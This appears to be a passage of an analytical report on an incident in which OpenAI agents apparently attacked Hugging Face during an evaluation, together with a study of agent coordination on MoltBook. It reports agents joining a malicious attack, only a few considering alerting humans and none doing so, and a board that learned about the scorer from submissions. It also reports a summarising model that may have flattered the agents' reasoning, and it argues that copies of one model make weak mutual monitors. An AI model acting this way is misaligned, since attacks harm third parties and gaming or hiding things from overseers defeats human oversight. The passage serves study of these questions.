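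The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything they saw, including all but one of the transcripts, dated from 7 July or later. What is known about the boards of May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators acknowledge that they wrote with some concern not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions.

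The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries make the agents' reasoning seem better than it was and exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. Exaggerating coordination would make any group look more like a single agent.

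Findings about who posted what, and when, are much less exposed to this problem than others. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and 6 more to a likely agent, so these findings are well supported. The labels for motives and leadership depend on Sol's judgement. Repeating the labelling with a model from another company would be a useful check, although models from different companies also share many errors.

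Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that a common answer to warnings about rogue AI, that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side, "came up short" in its first real test. The transcripts offer some support. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did. But nobody had asked these agents to guard anything, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the evaluation. The incident is better evidence against relying on copies of a model to police one another, because copies share the tendencies that need policing and are therefore likely to fail together.

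### Two million agents and few replies

MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, is a good test of whether shared models and a place to talk are enough to unite a group. It has more than two million members, which post, comment and vote without human scripts, and many of them run on the same few commercial models. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents that looked like ordinary members to post three kinds of task there.

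The hardest tasks were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of problems at the limit of what models could then solve. The next hardest were primary-school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts scattered across different agents' comments. The easiest were to continue a count, with each agent adding the next number.

| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
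| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Sums with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

The network answered 0.14% of the exam questions correctly, or 0.19% if one correct comment anywhere in the discussion is enough. GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Most of that gap comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, while the two models alone scored 14.3% and 20.0%. With so few questions, those differences amount to two and four answers.

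The sums show that the agents could combine information from others. Agents tried to solve a sum in twelve comments, and eleven of their answers were correct. But few agents answered. Discussions across MoltBook rarely went beyond a single round of replies, so the planted posts were not unusually dull.

Copies of capable models don't form a team just because they can read one another's messages. MoltBook's agents had nothing to gain from finishing a stranger's count. The OpenAI agents were far more talkative, and 53 of them posted 1,188 messages, about 22 each, in the three hours after the main board's first message. They had a common obstacle, a reason to expect that others could help with it, and probably some training in collaboration. The two groups differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most, but one could find out by giving MoltBook's agents a problem that blocks all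 of them and that none can solve alone.

Li and colleagues tested for collective intelligence, which they define as a group outperforming its best member. This is different from the group having a goal. A group could share an aim but be too disorganised to achieve it. A group with one self-appointed coordinator could also pass all three tests while pursuing only the coordinator's aim. A post without a reply is ambiguous too, because the network is so large that the other agents may never have seen it.

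No one has run the same comparison on the OpenAI agents. Wijk and colleagues believe that the board achieved things that even a long-running lone agent could not have, but say they can't be sure without further experiments. The case is strong for results that depend on learning about the scorer from submissions. An agent stops running once it submits, so it can't use what its own submission reveals, but the agents still on the board can. That makes the group more capable than any member, and would do so even if every agent cared only about its own score.
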